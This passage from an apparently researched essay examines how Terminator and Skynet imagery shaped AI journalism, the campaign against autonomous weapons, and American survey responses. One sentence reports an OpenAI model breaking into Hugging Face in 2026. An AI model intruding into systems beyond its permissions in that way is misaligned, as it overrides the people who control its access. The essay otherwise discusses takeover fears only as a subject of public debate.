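Two other guides cover AI reporting as a whole. In *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) were mainly worried about hype. They drew the list from more than 50 articles in major publications, and the overuse of robot images was one of the habits they found (*Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, AI as Normal Technology). UNESCO's *Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a handbook for journalism teachers, reprints their checklist. In a foreword, Charlie Beckett of the London School of Economics says that an online search for AI brings up shiny robots that look both exciting and frightening. In another, the former UNESCO official Guy Berger names warfare among the fields in which reporters should question what their sources tell them about AI.

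| Guidance | Date | What it asks for | Main reason | Weapons or military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2015, updated later | No explicit rule; ridicules armed robots | Goals matter, and bodies and malice don't | Puts autonomous weapons first of two main dangers |
| AI Myths | Undated; cites work from 2020 | No humanoid robots unless the story is about them | Most AI is software; the pictures repeat stereotypes | Mentions the campaign against killer robots as more serious |
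| Kapoor and Narayanan | September 2022 | Fewer robot pictures | They suggest that AI tools have bodies | Not part of the advice on pictures |
| Dihal and Duarte | 2023 | No science fiction; show real uses and people | Misinformed people can't influence how society uses AI | Armed androids misrepresent autonomous weapons |
| UNESCO | 2023 | Question popular narratives about AI | The public needs independent, realistic reporting | Names warfare as a field to scrutinise |

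### Why newsrooms kept the robots

In late October 2019, the week *Terminator: Dark Fate* opened, a BBC News reporter asked AI researchers about the films for *Why Terminator*, the article that Yglesias later cited in favour of the comparison. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethics researcher then at the University of Bath, complained about outlets that use film stills to illustrate small technical advances, and said she skips over them like adverts. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, assumes they are clickbait. Bryson wanted journalists to show the cubicles where people at Google or Facebook build AI.

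Neither of them wanted journalists to keep quiet about weapons. Lawrence thought the new film might make people consider "what future wars will look like", and Bryson said it was good to get people thinking about autonomous weapons. In the same article, Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook, dismissed AI takeover, saying of uncontrollable, all-powerful AI that "that's not going to happen". These researchers disliked the film and doubted takeover, but embarrassment about the film doesn't seem to have put them off discussing weapons.

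The BBC News article carried several pictures from the *Terminator* films. The reporter agreed with Bryson about the pictures and ended by asking readers to be honest about whether they would have clicked on the story "if it didn't have a killer robot photo".

Clicks only partly explain why newsrooms use robot pictures. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, Marina Adami, who admitted to having used such pictures herself, interviewed Maggie Mustaklem, a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. Mustaklem blamed the way newsrooms work. She said most journalists rely on stock photo libraries, which offer little for AI except robots, brains and blue code. A separate department usually chooses the picture close to the deadline, so the person who understands the story has no say and nobody has time to look for something better. She thought these pictures had developed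 in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and that designers had since made them more lifelike without rethinking them.

Mustaklem advised reporters to work out what kind of AI a story is about and give the picture desk a few keywords. She admitted that this wouldn't always be enough. One of her healthcare clients couldn't use anything in the free library run by Better Images of AI, the project behind the guide by Dihal and Duarte. Image generators don't easily solve the problem either, because they were trained on the same science fiction pictures, as VentureBeat's robot with the knives suggests. Mustaklem thought accurate pictures might increase readers' engagement with stories about AI. The reporter who wrote about *Dark Fate* believed roughly the opposite, and neither of them had figures to support their view.

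If Mustaklem is right about how newsrooms work, we can't infer much about what editors think of a subject from the pictures they choose. An editor can put a robot above a serious article on targeting software because it was the first picture in the image library, and an outlet that bans robot pictures may differ only in having bought a better library.

### When the story is about a weapon

Most of this advice concerns pictures of robots above stories about software. In *Visuals of AI in the military domain*, Nadibaidze (2024) argues that a picture of an armed robot also misleads when the story is about a weapon, although it seems easier to defend there. She is a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, where she worked on a project about how AI weapons affect international norms.

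She found white or metallic humanoids that held guns, pressed nuclear buttons or marched in ranks with angry faces. The common name for autonomous weapons, "killer robots", seems to encourage editors to pick such pictures, often with red eyes. Some outlets printed one with a caption explaining that killer robots do not look like this. Specialists also used such images. In April 2024, diplomats arriving at an international conference in Vienna on regulating autonomous weapons passed a cut-out of a metallic robot at the entrance. Campaigners also use robots to attract attention, though some have complained about film stills. The mascot of the Stop Killer Robots campaign is a friendly robot called David Wreckham.

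Other pictures of military AI look more sober but aren't much more accurate. Some show soldiers in virtual reality headsets against a blue background, and the Dutch government promoted its 2023 summit on military AI with one of these. Many outlets use photographs from the US Department of Defense because they are free. As a result, articles on autonomous weapons often show the MQ-9 Reaper, an American drone that isn't an autonomous weapon.

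Nadibaidze's first objection to the humanoids comes from Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who supports a ban on autonomous weapons. He considers references to the *Terminator* films inappropriate because they suggest that these weapons belong to the future, when armed forces are already developing and using them. She also objects that the pictures suggest conscious machines will replace soldiers and fight "robot wars". Armed forces mostly plan to have people and machines work together, and many of the legal and ethical problems come from that arrangement, since it can be hard to tell who made a decision. Finally, she argues that showing robots turning on their creators makes the outcome look inevitable, so viewers forget the people who chose to develop the technology and send it into battle.

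Her point about replacement applies better to software that advises an officer than to autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon does take over choosing the target, which a person used to do, so a picture that suggests replacement is partly accurate.

Her last objection, the most relevant to crowding out, is that pictures of shiny robots with guns risk distracting people from less dramatic military uses of AI, such as logistics, data analysis and decision support. If so, using the film's image pushes part of military AI out of view, and avoiding the image would help. Readers would find it very hard to recognise Lavender, the Israeli targeting software, in a picture of a chrome soldier. But Nadibaidze worked from examples and did not count the pictures or test what readers learned from them.

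She wanted pictures to show the people who build and operate the systems and those who may suffer from them, civilians as well as soldiers, and gave photographs of destroyed buildings as an example. She acknowledged that this could be difficult, because researchers often have no say over their book covers and free military photographs tend to show exercises. Many outlets had already stopped using robot pictures by 2024. The law blog Opinio Juris, for instance, illustrated a series on military AI with ordinary photographs of soldiers, drones and fighter jets.

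### How much of the coverage was frightening?

In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute, reports that most of the research he reviewed found news coverage of AI too positive. In a 2018 study of British news by his institute, nearly 60% of articles on AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A later review of 30 studies found "largely positive evaluations". Researchers who complain about robot pictures often assume the opposite, and Nielsen writes that many computer scientists privately describe the coverage as relentlessly negative and "obsessed with 'killer robots'". He agreed that such articles exist, illustrated with stills of the T-600, one of the robots in the Terminator films.

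*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the longest record, covering more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots in The New York Times from 1986 to 2016. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed. In most years the newspaper published two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones.

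Fear of losing control of AI did grow to more than three times its 1980s share of AI articles. But the workers marked it only 231 times across thirty years of coverage, and one vote from the three was enough for it to count. Fast and Horvitz put this fear, with Skynet as an example, in a separate category from military applications such as robotic soldiers and killer drones. They describe loss of control, ethics and jobs as growing worries and do not comment on how the military category changed. The newspaper's own subject keywords show that the military was never absent, though. "Space weapons" was among the keywords most closely associated with AI in the late 1980s, as were "drones" and "military vehicles" in the early 2000s.

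The tone also depends on the topic. *Population health AI researchers’ perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* covers 90 newspaper articles on AI in health, many of them from *The Times*, *The Daily Telegraph* and *The Guardian*. Of the 90, 86.7% were positive.

Coverage has become more negative since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, though perhaps not because of AI. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, compared 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, using 12,924 articles from January 2022 to September 2024. Two language models classified the tone of each article and summarised its moral in a sentence. An estimated 33.1% of North American articles about AI were negative, against at most 14.7% in any other region. But so were 40.8% of North American articles that mentioned AI without being mainly about it. North American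 journalists were therefore more negative in general, and slightly less negative about AI than about other subjects. Their articles on AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a moral about caution, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points once Piper and Pearman adjusted for the general difference in tone.

Headlines also suggest a good deal of worry about AI, but nothing close to an obsession with killer robots. A global study summarised in *The guarded engagement loop* found that most headlines were neutral and that negative ones outnumbered positive ones. In the richer countries of the Global North, about 24% were negative.

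Knowing which dangers the frightening articles covered is more useful for judging whether some risks crowded out others. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied 12,385 articles from six countries that described harm from AI between 2022 and 2024, and sorted the harms into seven categories. In American outlets, social, economic and environmental harm was the most common, appearing in 37.3% of articles. Malicious use, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, came next at 31.1%, and failures of AI systems, including loss of control, appeared in 20.0%.

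None of the seven categories is for weapons or military AI. An article about a drone that chooses its own targets would probably count as malicious use, and one about a program that recommends the wrong house as a target might count as a system failure, so the percentages can't show how much attention military AI received. The categories come from a widely used list of AI risks that MIT researchers compiled from 56 earlier lists. That list also includes AI systems that escape human control, which is much closer to Skynet, so the lack of a weapons category shouldn't be read as embarrassment about the film.

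*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes large-scale research on how people talk about AI as still fairly limited. These studies measure words, so they would not count a film still above a cheerful article. They show that press coverage was less frightening than many researchers believed, but not how often it used robot pictures.

### Which danger the advice played down

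A newspaper that followed the guides would change the picture above a story on autonomous weapons but could leave the story itself alone. A story on AI takeover might have to change too. Dihal and Duarte object that humanoid robots "sow misplaced fears about AI overthrowing or replacing humans", and that pictures of robots deep in thought make people expect superintelligence soon and overlook current problems. They are telling journalists that the fear itself is mistaken, as well as the picture. Kapoor and Narayanan's first pitfall is describing AI systems as acting without human supervision, or implying "that they may soon be able to do so". That was reasonable advice about most software in 2022, but a reporter who still followed it in July 2026 could not have explained how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face.

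The same rule could cause problems in reporting on weapons, although it probably wasn't written with them in mind. The *AI and Responsible Journalism Toolkit*, a collection of advice for journalists from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also recommends guidelines by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman that stress human oversight and control. A reporter who applied such advice too literally might play down the absence of a human decision, which is what makes these weapons controversial. Neither the guides nor the content studies give an example of this mistake.

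There is a little evidence that the film prompts people to discuss the military. *See Spot save lives* examines tweets about the four-legged robots made by Boston Dynamics, about 400 of which mentioned *Terminator*. Some people referred to the film and to Skynet to express suspicion about the connections between the company, the armed forces and Google, which then owned it. These people were not journalists and risked little by joking on Twitter, but the film did not deter them from raising the military connection.

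On weapons, the guides advised journalists only to avoid robot pictures, and those that discuss weapons at any length treat them as a serious matter that bad pictures obscure. Showing that the advice still reduced coverage of autonomous weapons would require comparing newsrooms' reporting before and after they adopted it. The content studies did not attempt this, and most newsrooms seem to have kept using robot pictures anyway.

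## Did the link with science fiction keep disarmament groups away from autonomous weapons?

Newspapers already covered the subject of the guides for journalists, but in the late 2000s there was no campaign against autonomous weapons, and disarmament groups had to decide whether to start one. When a few scientists asked the large humanitarian organisations for help, the organisations refused, partly because of the link with science fiction. They changed their minds in 2012, and the campaign they founded talked constantly about armed robots but deliberately left out Skynet.

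Most of the evidence comes from Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, who began following the issue of autonomous weapons in 2007, years before the campaign against them existed. *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter, 2016) examines how science fiction affected that campaign. Scholars often claim that popular culture influences world politics, but she noted that they rarely observe it happening. She interviewed advocates on both sides of the debate, held a focus group, carried out a content analysis and spent two years observing the campaign. She calls it a "disabling effect" when science fiction makes a policy issue seem unserious and therefore harder to raise.

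Carpenter calls the study a plausibility probe, meaning a first look at whether an idea deserves a proper test. It covers one campaign and doesn't compare it with a campaign against a similar weapon that Hollywood had ignored. The study can therefore show that people worried about science fiction, but not how much sooner they would have acted without it.

In an earlier book covering the same years, *"Lost" Causes* (2014), Carpenter asked why activists take up some causes and pass over others. She answered that the relationships between organisations, people and issues "make all the difference", an explanation that has little to do with films. The difference between her two explanations is worth taking seriously because she followed the same events in both works.

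### "You don't need a norm for science fiction"

Some academics had called for a ban on autonomous weapons since at least 2004. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield, became one of the best known. He objected on the basis of the laws of war, which require an attacker to distinguish combatants from civilians. In 2008 he told reporters that he could see "no way that autonomous robots can deliver this for us". In 2009 he and several colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a small network of scientists and philosophers. ICRAC proposed an international norm against the weapons at a meeting in Berlin the next year.

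Carpenter pointed out in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014) that the scientists' mission statement did not mention science fiction. But by 2007 newspapers were already using *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* to explain developments in military robotics, so anyone the scientists approached had probably seen the subject explained that way.

In the opening pages of her book, which she posted on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter describes asking leading people in mainstream disarmament organisations about autonomous weapons in 2009. Many were bemused. They told her that civilians in war zones faced much more serious threats and that nobody had yet built or used these weapons. "You don't need a norm for science fiction," one of them said. Science fiction also came up when she spoke to an officer at Human Rights Watch, which later led the campaign. Part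 of the problem was what campaigners called the "giggle factor", the risk that people would laugh at the subject before thinking about it. As late as the spring of 2011, no non-governmental organisation (NGO) had formally put autonomous weapons on its agenda.

The remark about norms could mean that the subject was silly and that a serious organisation would embarrass itself by raising it. It could also mean that the weapons did not exist and that people with small budgets should deal with the ones that did. The second reading does not depend on a link with science fiction, and it fits fairly well with the other reasons Carpenter heard in 2009, about more serious threats and undeveloped weapons.

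But that remark was not her only evidence. In *The SkyNet factor* she wrote that the NGOs had turned ICRAC down "precisely because of the hype around such weapons". They worried that people would dismiss the issue as science fiction, or that critics would accuse them of whipping up Hollywood-style fears. The earliest NGO statement on the weapons suggests the same worry, since it answers the objection in advance. It concedes that "some may dismiss the development of autonomous military robots as 'science fiction'" but insists that the technology is getting closer.

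Carpenter's research is better evidence than anything in the dispute over how to describe AI takeover. Several organisations declined to take up autonomous weapons, and people who worked in them gave the resemblance to science fiction as a reason, whereas the researchers in the takeover dispute complained about the film but kept discussing their subject. Carpenter was also asking at the time, so she did not have to rely only on what campaigners remembered once the issue had become respectable.

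### How campaigners judge a cause

Disarmament groups reject most of the causes that people bring to them. Before adopting one, they judge whether it is ready for a campaign, and autonomous weapons did badly on almost every criterion. According to E-International Relations' *Review* of Carpenter's book, she thinks a cause is easier to adopt if it has an obviously vulnerable victim, an obviously guilty perpetrator, a clear problem with a credible solution, and some emotional appeal. It should also differ from an organisation's existing work, but not too much.

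In 2009 autonomous weapons had no victims. A campaigner against landmines could bring a survivor to a meeting with a minister, but Sharkey could bring only an argument about what robots would be unable to do. There was no perpetrator either, because no army had yet used the weapons he wanted to ban. He did propose a treaty, a kind of solution that disarmament groups knew well. On this account, the groups might have turned him down even without the link with science fiction.

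Before the campaign began, Carpenter (2011) compared several weapons in *Vetting the Advocacy Agenda*. Campaigners had taken up the issues of landmines and blinding lasers, which international norms now restrict, but not those of depleted uranium and autonomous weapons. Carpenter attributed the difference to the choices of a few highly connected organisations.

Nobody thinks of depleted uranium as science fiction, yet the big organisations mostly left it alone. Armies use this dense metal in armour-piercing shells, and critics say it has harmed the health of thousands of people in conflict zones. It also has a long history of use and determined opponents. Carpenter adds fuel-air explosives and "pain weapons" to the list of neglected weapons. If so many ordinary weapons fail to attract a campaign, the early neglect of autonomous weapons doesn't need a special explanation.

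A resemblance to science fiction does not always keep disarmament groups away. A laser that destroys eyesight sounds at least as much like science fiction as a robot sentry does, yet there is a norm against blinding lasers. Lasers, however, had no fictional counterpart as familiar to journalists as Skynet.

The same thing happens outside disarmament, even when nobody fears ridicule. In the preface to her book, Carpenter recalls a December 2006 meeting in Cologne about children whom foreign soldiers had fathered in wartime. Activists presented case data, statistics and arguments based on rights, but a representative of UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, said at the end that they remained "to be convinced of the merit" of treating the children as a specific group.

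The science fiction explanation is compatible with the one based on relationships between organisations, though. Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) influence other groups because governments take them seriously. Ridicule would damage that reputation, so the organisations whose support the scientists most needed also had the most to lose by giving it. Smaller groups could then wait for a large one to go first. In this version, the fear of sounding like a film mattered because the most influential organisations felt it. Carpenter's material is consistent with this, but it does not show how much of the delay came from the film and how much from the lack of victims.

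### What changed by 2012

In September 2011 Jakob Kellenberger, the ICRC's outgoing president, acknowledged in a speech that fully autonomous weapons raised ethical issues. He did not call for a ban, but a disarmament officer who wanted to bring up the subject at work could now cite the ICRC's president instead of a group of roboticists.

In April 2012, Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons and humanitarian law, became the first international NGO to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. Carpenter writes in Duck of Minerva's *Networks in Arms* that campaigners tended to organise around single weapons, such as small arms or depleted uranium, and lacked a central organisation for humanitarian arms control in general. Article 36 filled that gap, so groups set up to oppose other weapons no longer had to take up each new one.

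Concern over deaths from drone strikes had also grown. A drone has a human operator, so it is not an autonomous weapon, and Carpenter kept the two issues separate. People nevertheless connected them, and she thinks this helps explain why autonomous weapons became prominent when they did. Someone who had read about drone strikes didn't need a film to imagine an aircraft that chose its own targets. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, Carpenter asks why the organisations decided to seek a ban on a weapon that did not exist and that the public barely knew about, rather than start with armed drones, which already troubled so many people.

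A reader of her blog suggested another cause, that success against cluster munitions had left campaigners with time for something new. She replied that many such factors mattered, but that they often worked through the links people saw between issues.

Seven organisations, including Human Rights Watch and ICRAC, founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012, according to the campaign's *Campaigners Kit* (2020). On 19 November, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* (2012), a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It uses "killer robots" to mean fully autonomous weapons, and cites predictions that armies might have them within 20 to 30 years. It mainly argues that such weapons would be inconsistent with international humanitarian law.

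Carpenter called *Losing Humanity* a watershed in a post on Duck of Minerva the day it appeared. Her earlier research had found that the presence or absence of Human Rights Watch and the ICRC was the best single predictor of whether a weapons campaign became prominent. A full report also committed an organisation in a way that a press release did not. *Losing Humanity* also brought focus to a scattered debate. People had been confusing autonomous weapons with drones, so the report distinguished weapons with a human "in the loop", who chooses the targets, from those with a human "on the loop", who can only intervene, and those with the human "out of the loop" altogether. It then concentrated on protecting civilians, the concern most likely to interest humanitarian lawyers and armed forces.

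Other organisations followed quickly. Thirty NGOs came to a conference in London in April 2013, just before the campaign's public launch outside Parliament, and 29 had signed up by mid-May. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called for national moratoria that month.

The link with science fiction had not weakened in the meantime. *Ban 'killer robots,' rights group urges* (Smith, 2012), a news story published on the day of the report, began with the words "Hollywood-style robots able to shoot people". If embarrassment alone had kept the organisations away, it should still have been keeping them away. They seem to have decided that they could put up with it. This was easier for the organisations that joined after Human Rights Watch, since any ridicule would fall mainly on the leader. The more likely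 reasons for Human Rights Watch to get involved are the ICRC's speech, the drones and the arrival of Article 36 as an ally.

So science fiction probably delayed the campaign, by an amount nobody can measure, but the film did not settle whether there would be one.

### A gear, a crosshair and a friendly robot

The campaigners had feared the comparison for years, but they chose a name that invited it. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of humanitarian disarmament, explained the reasoning by quoting Tyrion Lannister, a character in *Game of Thrones*: "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". Garlasco thought that if campaigners never mentioned science fiction, everyone in the room would be thinking about it, so it was better to bring it up, drop it and move on to the real world.

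In almost everything else, the campaigners tried to avoid Hollywood's imagery. They argued over the logo and settled on gears and a crosshair, with no red-eyed machine. Their friendly robot mascot, David Wreckham, was meant to show that the campaign had nothing against robots. "We love robots," said Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign. "Just don't weaponize them."

Campaigners also used different words for different audiences. They used "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people would understand it. With governments and military lawyers, they discussed "fully autonomous weapons", "meaningful human control", and whether a machine could weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. Article 36 had used this sort of language from the start. It compared the new weapons with existing sensor-fuzed munitions, which fire when a sensor detects a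 target, and objected to weapons "triggered automatically by the presence or proximity of their victim". That description doesn't mention robots and makes autonomous weapons sound similar to landmines, so a diplomat who had worked on the landmine treaty would have recognised the problem immediately.

The campaigners kept warning about the danger of autonomous weapons but left the Terminator out so that people would listen. Carpenter reports that they called this "de-science-fictionalizing".

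The press kept linking autonomous weapons to science fiction despite the campaign's objections. Wareham complained that the campaign had said in its first press release that it was not talking about the Terminator, and had kept repeating it. She took the "silly headlines" as a sign that the media "haven't grown up on this issue yet". When diplomats met in Geneva in May 2014 for the first UN discussions of the weapons, *The Wall Street Journal* ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots" above a still from *RoboCop*. Carpenter noted on Duck of Minerva that the editors of *Foreign Affairs* had added *Terminator* pictures and science fiction subheadings to an article by Denise Garcia, a scholar who supported the campaign. Several authors told Carpenter they were surprised and dismayed to find their arguments presented this way.

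The campaigners were slightly less strict than this suggests. Carpenter's 2016 article cites two pieces that Wareham published in 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on the campaign's website and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" for Human Rights Watch. Evidently she didn't mind fiction when it helped her make a point about armed machines, but she objected to other people choosing the film and the message.

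### The opponents and the charge of hype

The NGOs that had feared ridicule in 2009 were right to expect it. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers do. At the Geneva meeting he said the campaign's position rested on "pathos" and "hype". Nils Melzer, then at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, opened his slides with an image from *Terminator 2* and promised to be "objective" where others were "demonizing" the weapons.

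According to Carpenter, no campaigner mentioned *RoboCop* or the Terminator on the floor of that meeting. The speakers who brought up science fiction were defending the weapons, and they did it to make their opponents look hysterical. Carpenter was writing to defend the campaign against this charge, so her account may be sympathetic to it, but a whole room of diplomats could see Melzer's slide.

Greg McNeal, an American law professor, had accused the campaign of scaremongering before it launched. On Lawfare, a website about law and national security, he argued that a "fear meme" was central to its strategy. He quoted a supporter who began one sentence after another with "killer robots" and warned of their "march from science fiction to reality". McNeal had a point about the vocabulary, because a group that calls a weapon a killer robot can't expect everyone to ignore the association with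 science fiction.

The accusation of hype doesn't answer the legal argument. Arkin had a real case against Sharkey, that future machines might reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers, but the campaign's name made that case no stronger or weaker. Calling the campaigners' position hype let him suggest that they had no argument at all, and they had to spend part of their time showing that they did.

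Some later critics think the restraint did not go far enough. In *When stigmatization does not work*, Solovyeva and Hynek (2023) accuse the campaign of "over-securitization", which roughly means presenting the weapons as so extreme a threat that the alarm becomes counterproductive. They give this as a reason ten years of campaigning had produced no treaty. Bode and Huelss, who study how autonomous weapons affect international norms, share Stuart Russell's objection that science fiction makes the weapons seem to belong to the future. They add that it distracts from the autonomous features that armed forces have been gradually adding to ordinary weapons.

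Their criticism is fair, but the film was only part of the reason the problem sounded distant. The campaign wanted a pre-emptive ban, so regardless of the film, it had to say that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet.

### Leaving out Skynet

Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped found ICRAC and became one of the campaign's main speakers, told Carpenter that the campaigners had consciously decided to leave out the "Skynet" angle, the possibility that machine intelligence might itself threaten global security.

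This is the clearest evidence so far that anyone concerned about AI avoided a subject rather than an image. Asaro, who took part in the campaign, said that people had left the subject out on purpose. That decision removed a danger from the discussion, whereas Wareham wanted editors to drop the Terminator from headlines so that readers would pay attention to autonomous weapons.

A commenter had argued publicly for including it in November 2012, in a long reply to Carpenter's post about *Losing Humanity*. The commenter, whom she addressed as Mark, supported a ban but thought that protecting civilians was "a weak foundation" for one. The laws of war allow some civilian deaths, provided the harm is not excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The legal objection would therefore disappear if autonomous weapons became accurate enough, or if armies used them only in suitable places.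 He also doubted the report's confident claims about what robots could never understand. He thought campaigners who relied on these claims would get stuck in debates about the limits of AI, and might end up with a code of conduct instead of a treaty.

Mark's own reason for opposing robotic warfare was that "it poses a threat to humanity". Among other things, he feared that automated systems too complicated for anyone to understand might start a war on their own. His scenario included no robot soldiers, but as in *The Terminator*, machines begin a war that people did not choose. Unlike Skynet, the systems he described need no goals of their own and might simply react to one another.

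Carpenter's reply shows that campaigners might have left this out for reasons other than embarrassment. She wrote that experienced campaigners often use the part of an argument that will work on a particular audience, "leaving aside the rest, for purely strategic reasons". Human Rights Watch's mandate also required it to talk about human rights and humanitarian law, and it was used to working on civilian protection. A diplomat can ask a military lawyer whether a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians, but neither has an established way to discuss whether machine intelligence endangers the world.

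Asaro's statement is stronger evidence that the omission was deliberate than it is of the motive. Fear of ridicule was very likely part of the motive. The campaigners knew about the giggle factor, they had watched organisations turn the issue down, and opponents were already calling them hysterical. They also called the omitted subject "Skynet", which suggests they were thinking about how it would sound. But Human Rights Watch might have preferred an argument about civilians anyway, and one sentence from one participant isn't enough to distinguish the two motives. They were also hard to separate in practice, because sounding like a film makes an argument a bad one to put to a cautious government.

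Some supporters of a ban did discuss global security. In *Autonomous Weapons at Chatham House* (Opinio Juris, 2014), one of them answered the charge that a ban would lead to more deaths by describing a world in which "killer robot armies confront and fight each other". The writer warned of an arms race leading to "destabilization and the loss of human control", and called the matter one of "human and global security". Members of the coalition also argued that autonomous weapons might make governments quicker to go to war. They left aside a narrower idea, that the danger might come from the machine's intelligence as well as from the people who bought and deployed it.

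Asaro described a decision by people who worked on autonomous weapons to push aside something close to AI takeover for the sake of the weapons issue. This is the reverse of the usual complaint, that people worried about takeover pushed autonomous weapons aside. The two groups had a similar problem, and each responded by dismissing the part of the film that resembled the other's concern. Matthew Yglesias's imaginary AI safety researcher assures a party guest that nobody is worried about androids shooting people in the streets, and the disarmament campaigner assures a diplomat that nobody is talking about Skynet.

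In 2013 a coalition that wanted a weapons treaty had little to gain from an argument about superintelligence, and it might have lost the attention of governments that were just beginning to listen. The AI-risk community could also work on AI takeover without help from Human Rights Watch. The risk Mark described, in which military systems start or escalate a war through complexity or error, doesn't suit either group so well. Campaigners might drop it because it sounds like Skynet, and takeover researchers because the machines involved aren't especially intelligent.

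No one knows whether the omission did any harm. Carpenter did not find a campaigner who had prepared a paper on machine intelligence and then withdrawn it, and many members of the coalition may never have considered the subject part of their work. Asaro was among the scientists who had been thinking about these weapons the longest, so he was perhaps more aware than most of what was left out.

Asaro was still addressing the comparison with the film years later. In the Carnegie Council podcast interview *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020), the host asked him what was new in the technology. Before answering, he said that people "tend to picture something like The Terminator", and defined the weapons instead by how they select and engage targets.

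### The campaign's demands since then

The campaign has kept to that definition. Wareham wrote in 2020 that its goal had not changed since it began. The coalition, now known as Stop Killer Robots, calls for new international law on autonomy in weapons systems, according to its web page on the *Losing Humanity* report.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) broadens the argument against autonomous weapons by considering them under human rights law, which applies in peacetime as well as in war. It expects police forces as well as armies to use them. Its subtitle pairs the weapons with "digital decision-making", and it describes them as selecting and engaging targets on the basis of "sensor processing rather than human inputs". That description covers both a crude machine that fires at anything warm and a weapon controlled by the most advanced AI, but it excludes a program that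 advises a president to launch nuclear missiles, because a human would still give the order.

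## Does the phrase "killer robots" change what the public and governments think?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons chose a name, "killer robots", that would remind people of films. Some critics said the phrase frightened the public into opposing weapons it did not understand, while others worried that it made a serious subject sound like a joke. If either complaint is right, people should answer questions about these weapons differently when they hear "killer robots" than when they hear a duller phrase. Political scientists have tested this on Americans and found almost no difference. The effect on governments, which will decide whether there is a treaty, is harder to test.

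### Changing the name

Charli Carpenter, who had watched disarmament groups turn the issue down, ran an early test of the phrase's effect in 2013. Greg McNeal, the law professor who objected to the campaign's "fear meme", had also accused Human Rights Watch in *Forbes* of using "scare tactics". Carpenter noticed that his accusation makes sense only if the name "killer robots" makes people more afraid of the weapons, and she was preparing a survey that could test whether it does.

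The polling company YouGov put her questions to 1,000 Americans. The first asked how they felt about letting machines decide whom to target. Half read a version in dry military language about weapons, and the other half read about "lethal robots", which sound more like soldiers than equipment. For the second question, half were asked about the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" and half about a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons.

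Carpenter reported on Duck of Minerva that the wording made almost no difference, and that the small differences she saw were within the survey's margin of error. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40% of all respondents were strongly opposed. A majority also liked the idea of a campaign for a ban, whatever she called it.

The answers about the campaign are a better test of whether the phrase "killer robots" invites ridicule, because someone who finds it silly could still dislike the weapons but would probably be less keen on a campaign with that name. A reader of Carpenter's post predicted that opponents would use the association with *The Terminator* to belittle the issue. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both that possibility and the opposite one, and had found little effect either way. She did think the name had helped with press coverage, which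 campaigners told her had always been its main purpose.

Her test could have missed a small effect. Two random groups of 500 people can easily differ by up to six percentage points by chance, so a name that put off one person in thirty would not have shown up. If the phrase alarms some people and amuses others, their reactions could also cancel out in the average. Above all, the people answering YouGov's online survey had no reputation to lose, whereas the officers at disarmament groups who hesitated in 2009 were worried about what governments would think of them.

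### Asking about the films first

Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then looked at the films themselves in an article for *International Studies Quarterly*. They summarised it on Good Authority in a reply to Ed Finn, who had argued in *The New York Times* that stories about rogue machines were a "dangerous way to think about A.I."

Young and Carpenter gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several of them with killer robots, and asked which ones they had seen. Half got the list before the questions about autonomous weapons and half got it afterwards. Psychologists call showing the list first priming, because the films are then fresh in people's minds when they answer the questions about weapons. They also compared the two names again, this time using statistical techniques to check whether some other factor was hiding an effect.

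Neither the name nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons. Only the most devoted fans opposed them more strongly if they had answered the film questions first.

Fans of science fiction probably differ from other people in many ways, such as their age or interest in technology, so the films may not be the cause of their opposition. The evidence that the reminder affected the fans is stronger, because the order of the questions did not depend on anything about the respondents. However, the fans were a small part of a sample that was itself not very large.

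Carpenter's 2013 result and this one also can't be counted as two separate confirmations, because they may well draw on the same thousand people. The summary refers to "an earlier exploratory analysis", apparently hers, that found no effect of the name.

Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans dislike these weapons because of legitimate fears about them, not because of activists' language. They pointed out that few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words, and that most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons. This is some evidence for their conclusion, but people do not always know where their opinions come from. Seeing *The Terminator* at twelve may have shaped someone's sincere moral objection to machines that kill, even if they never think of the film.

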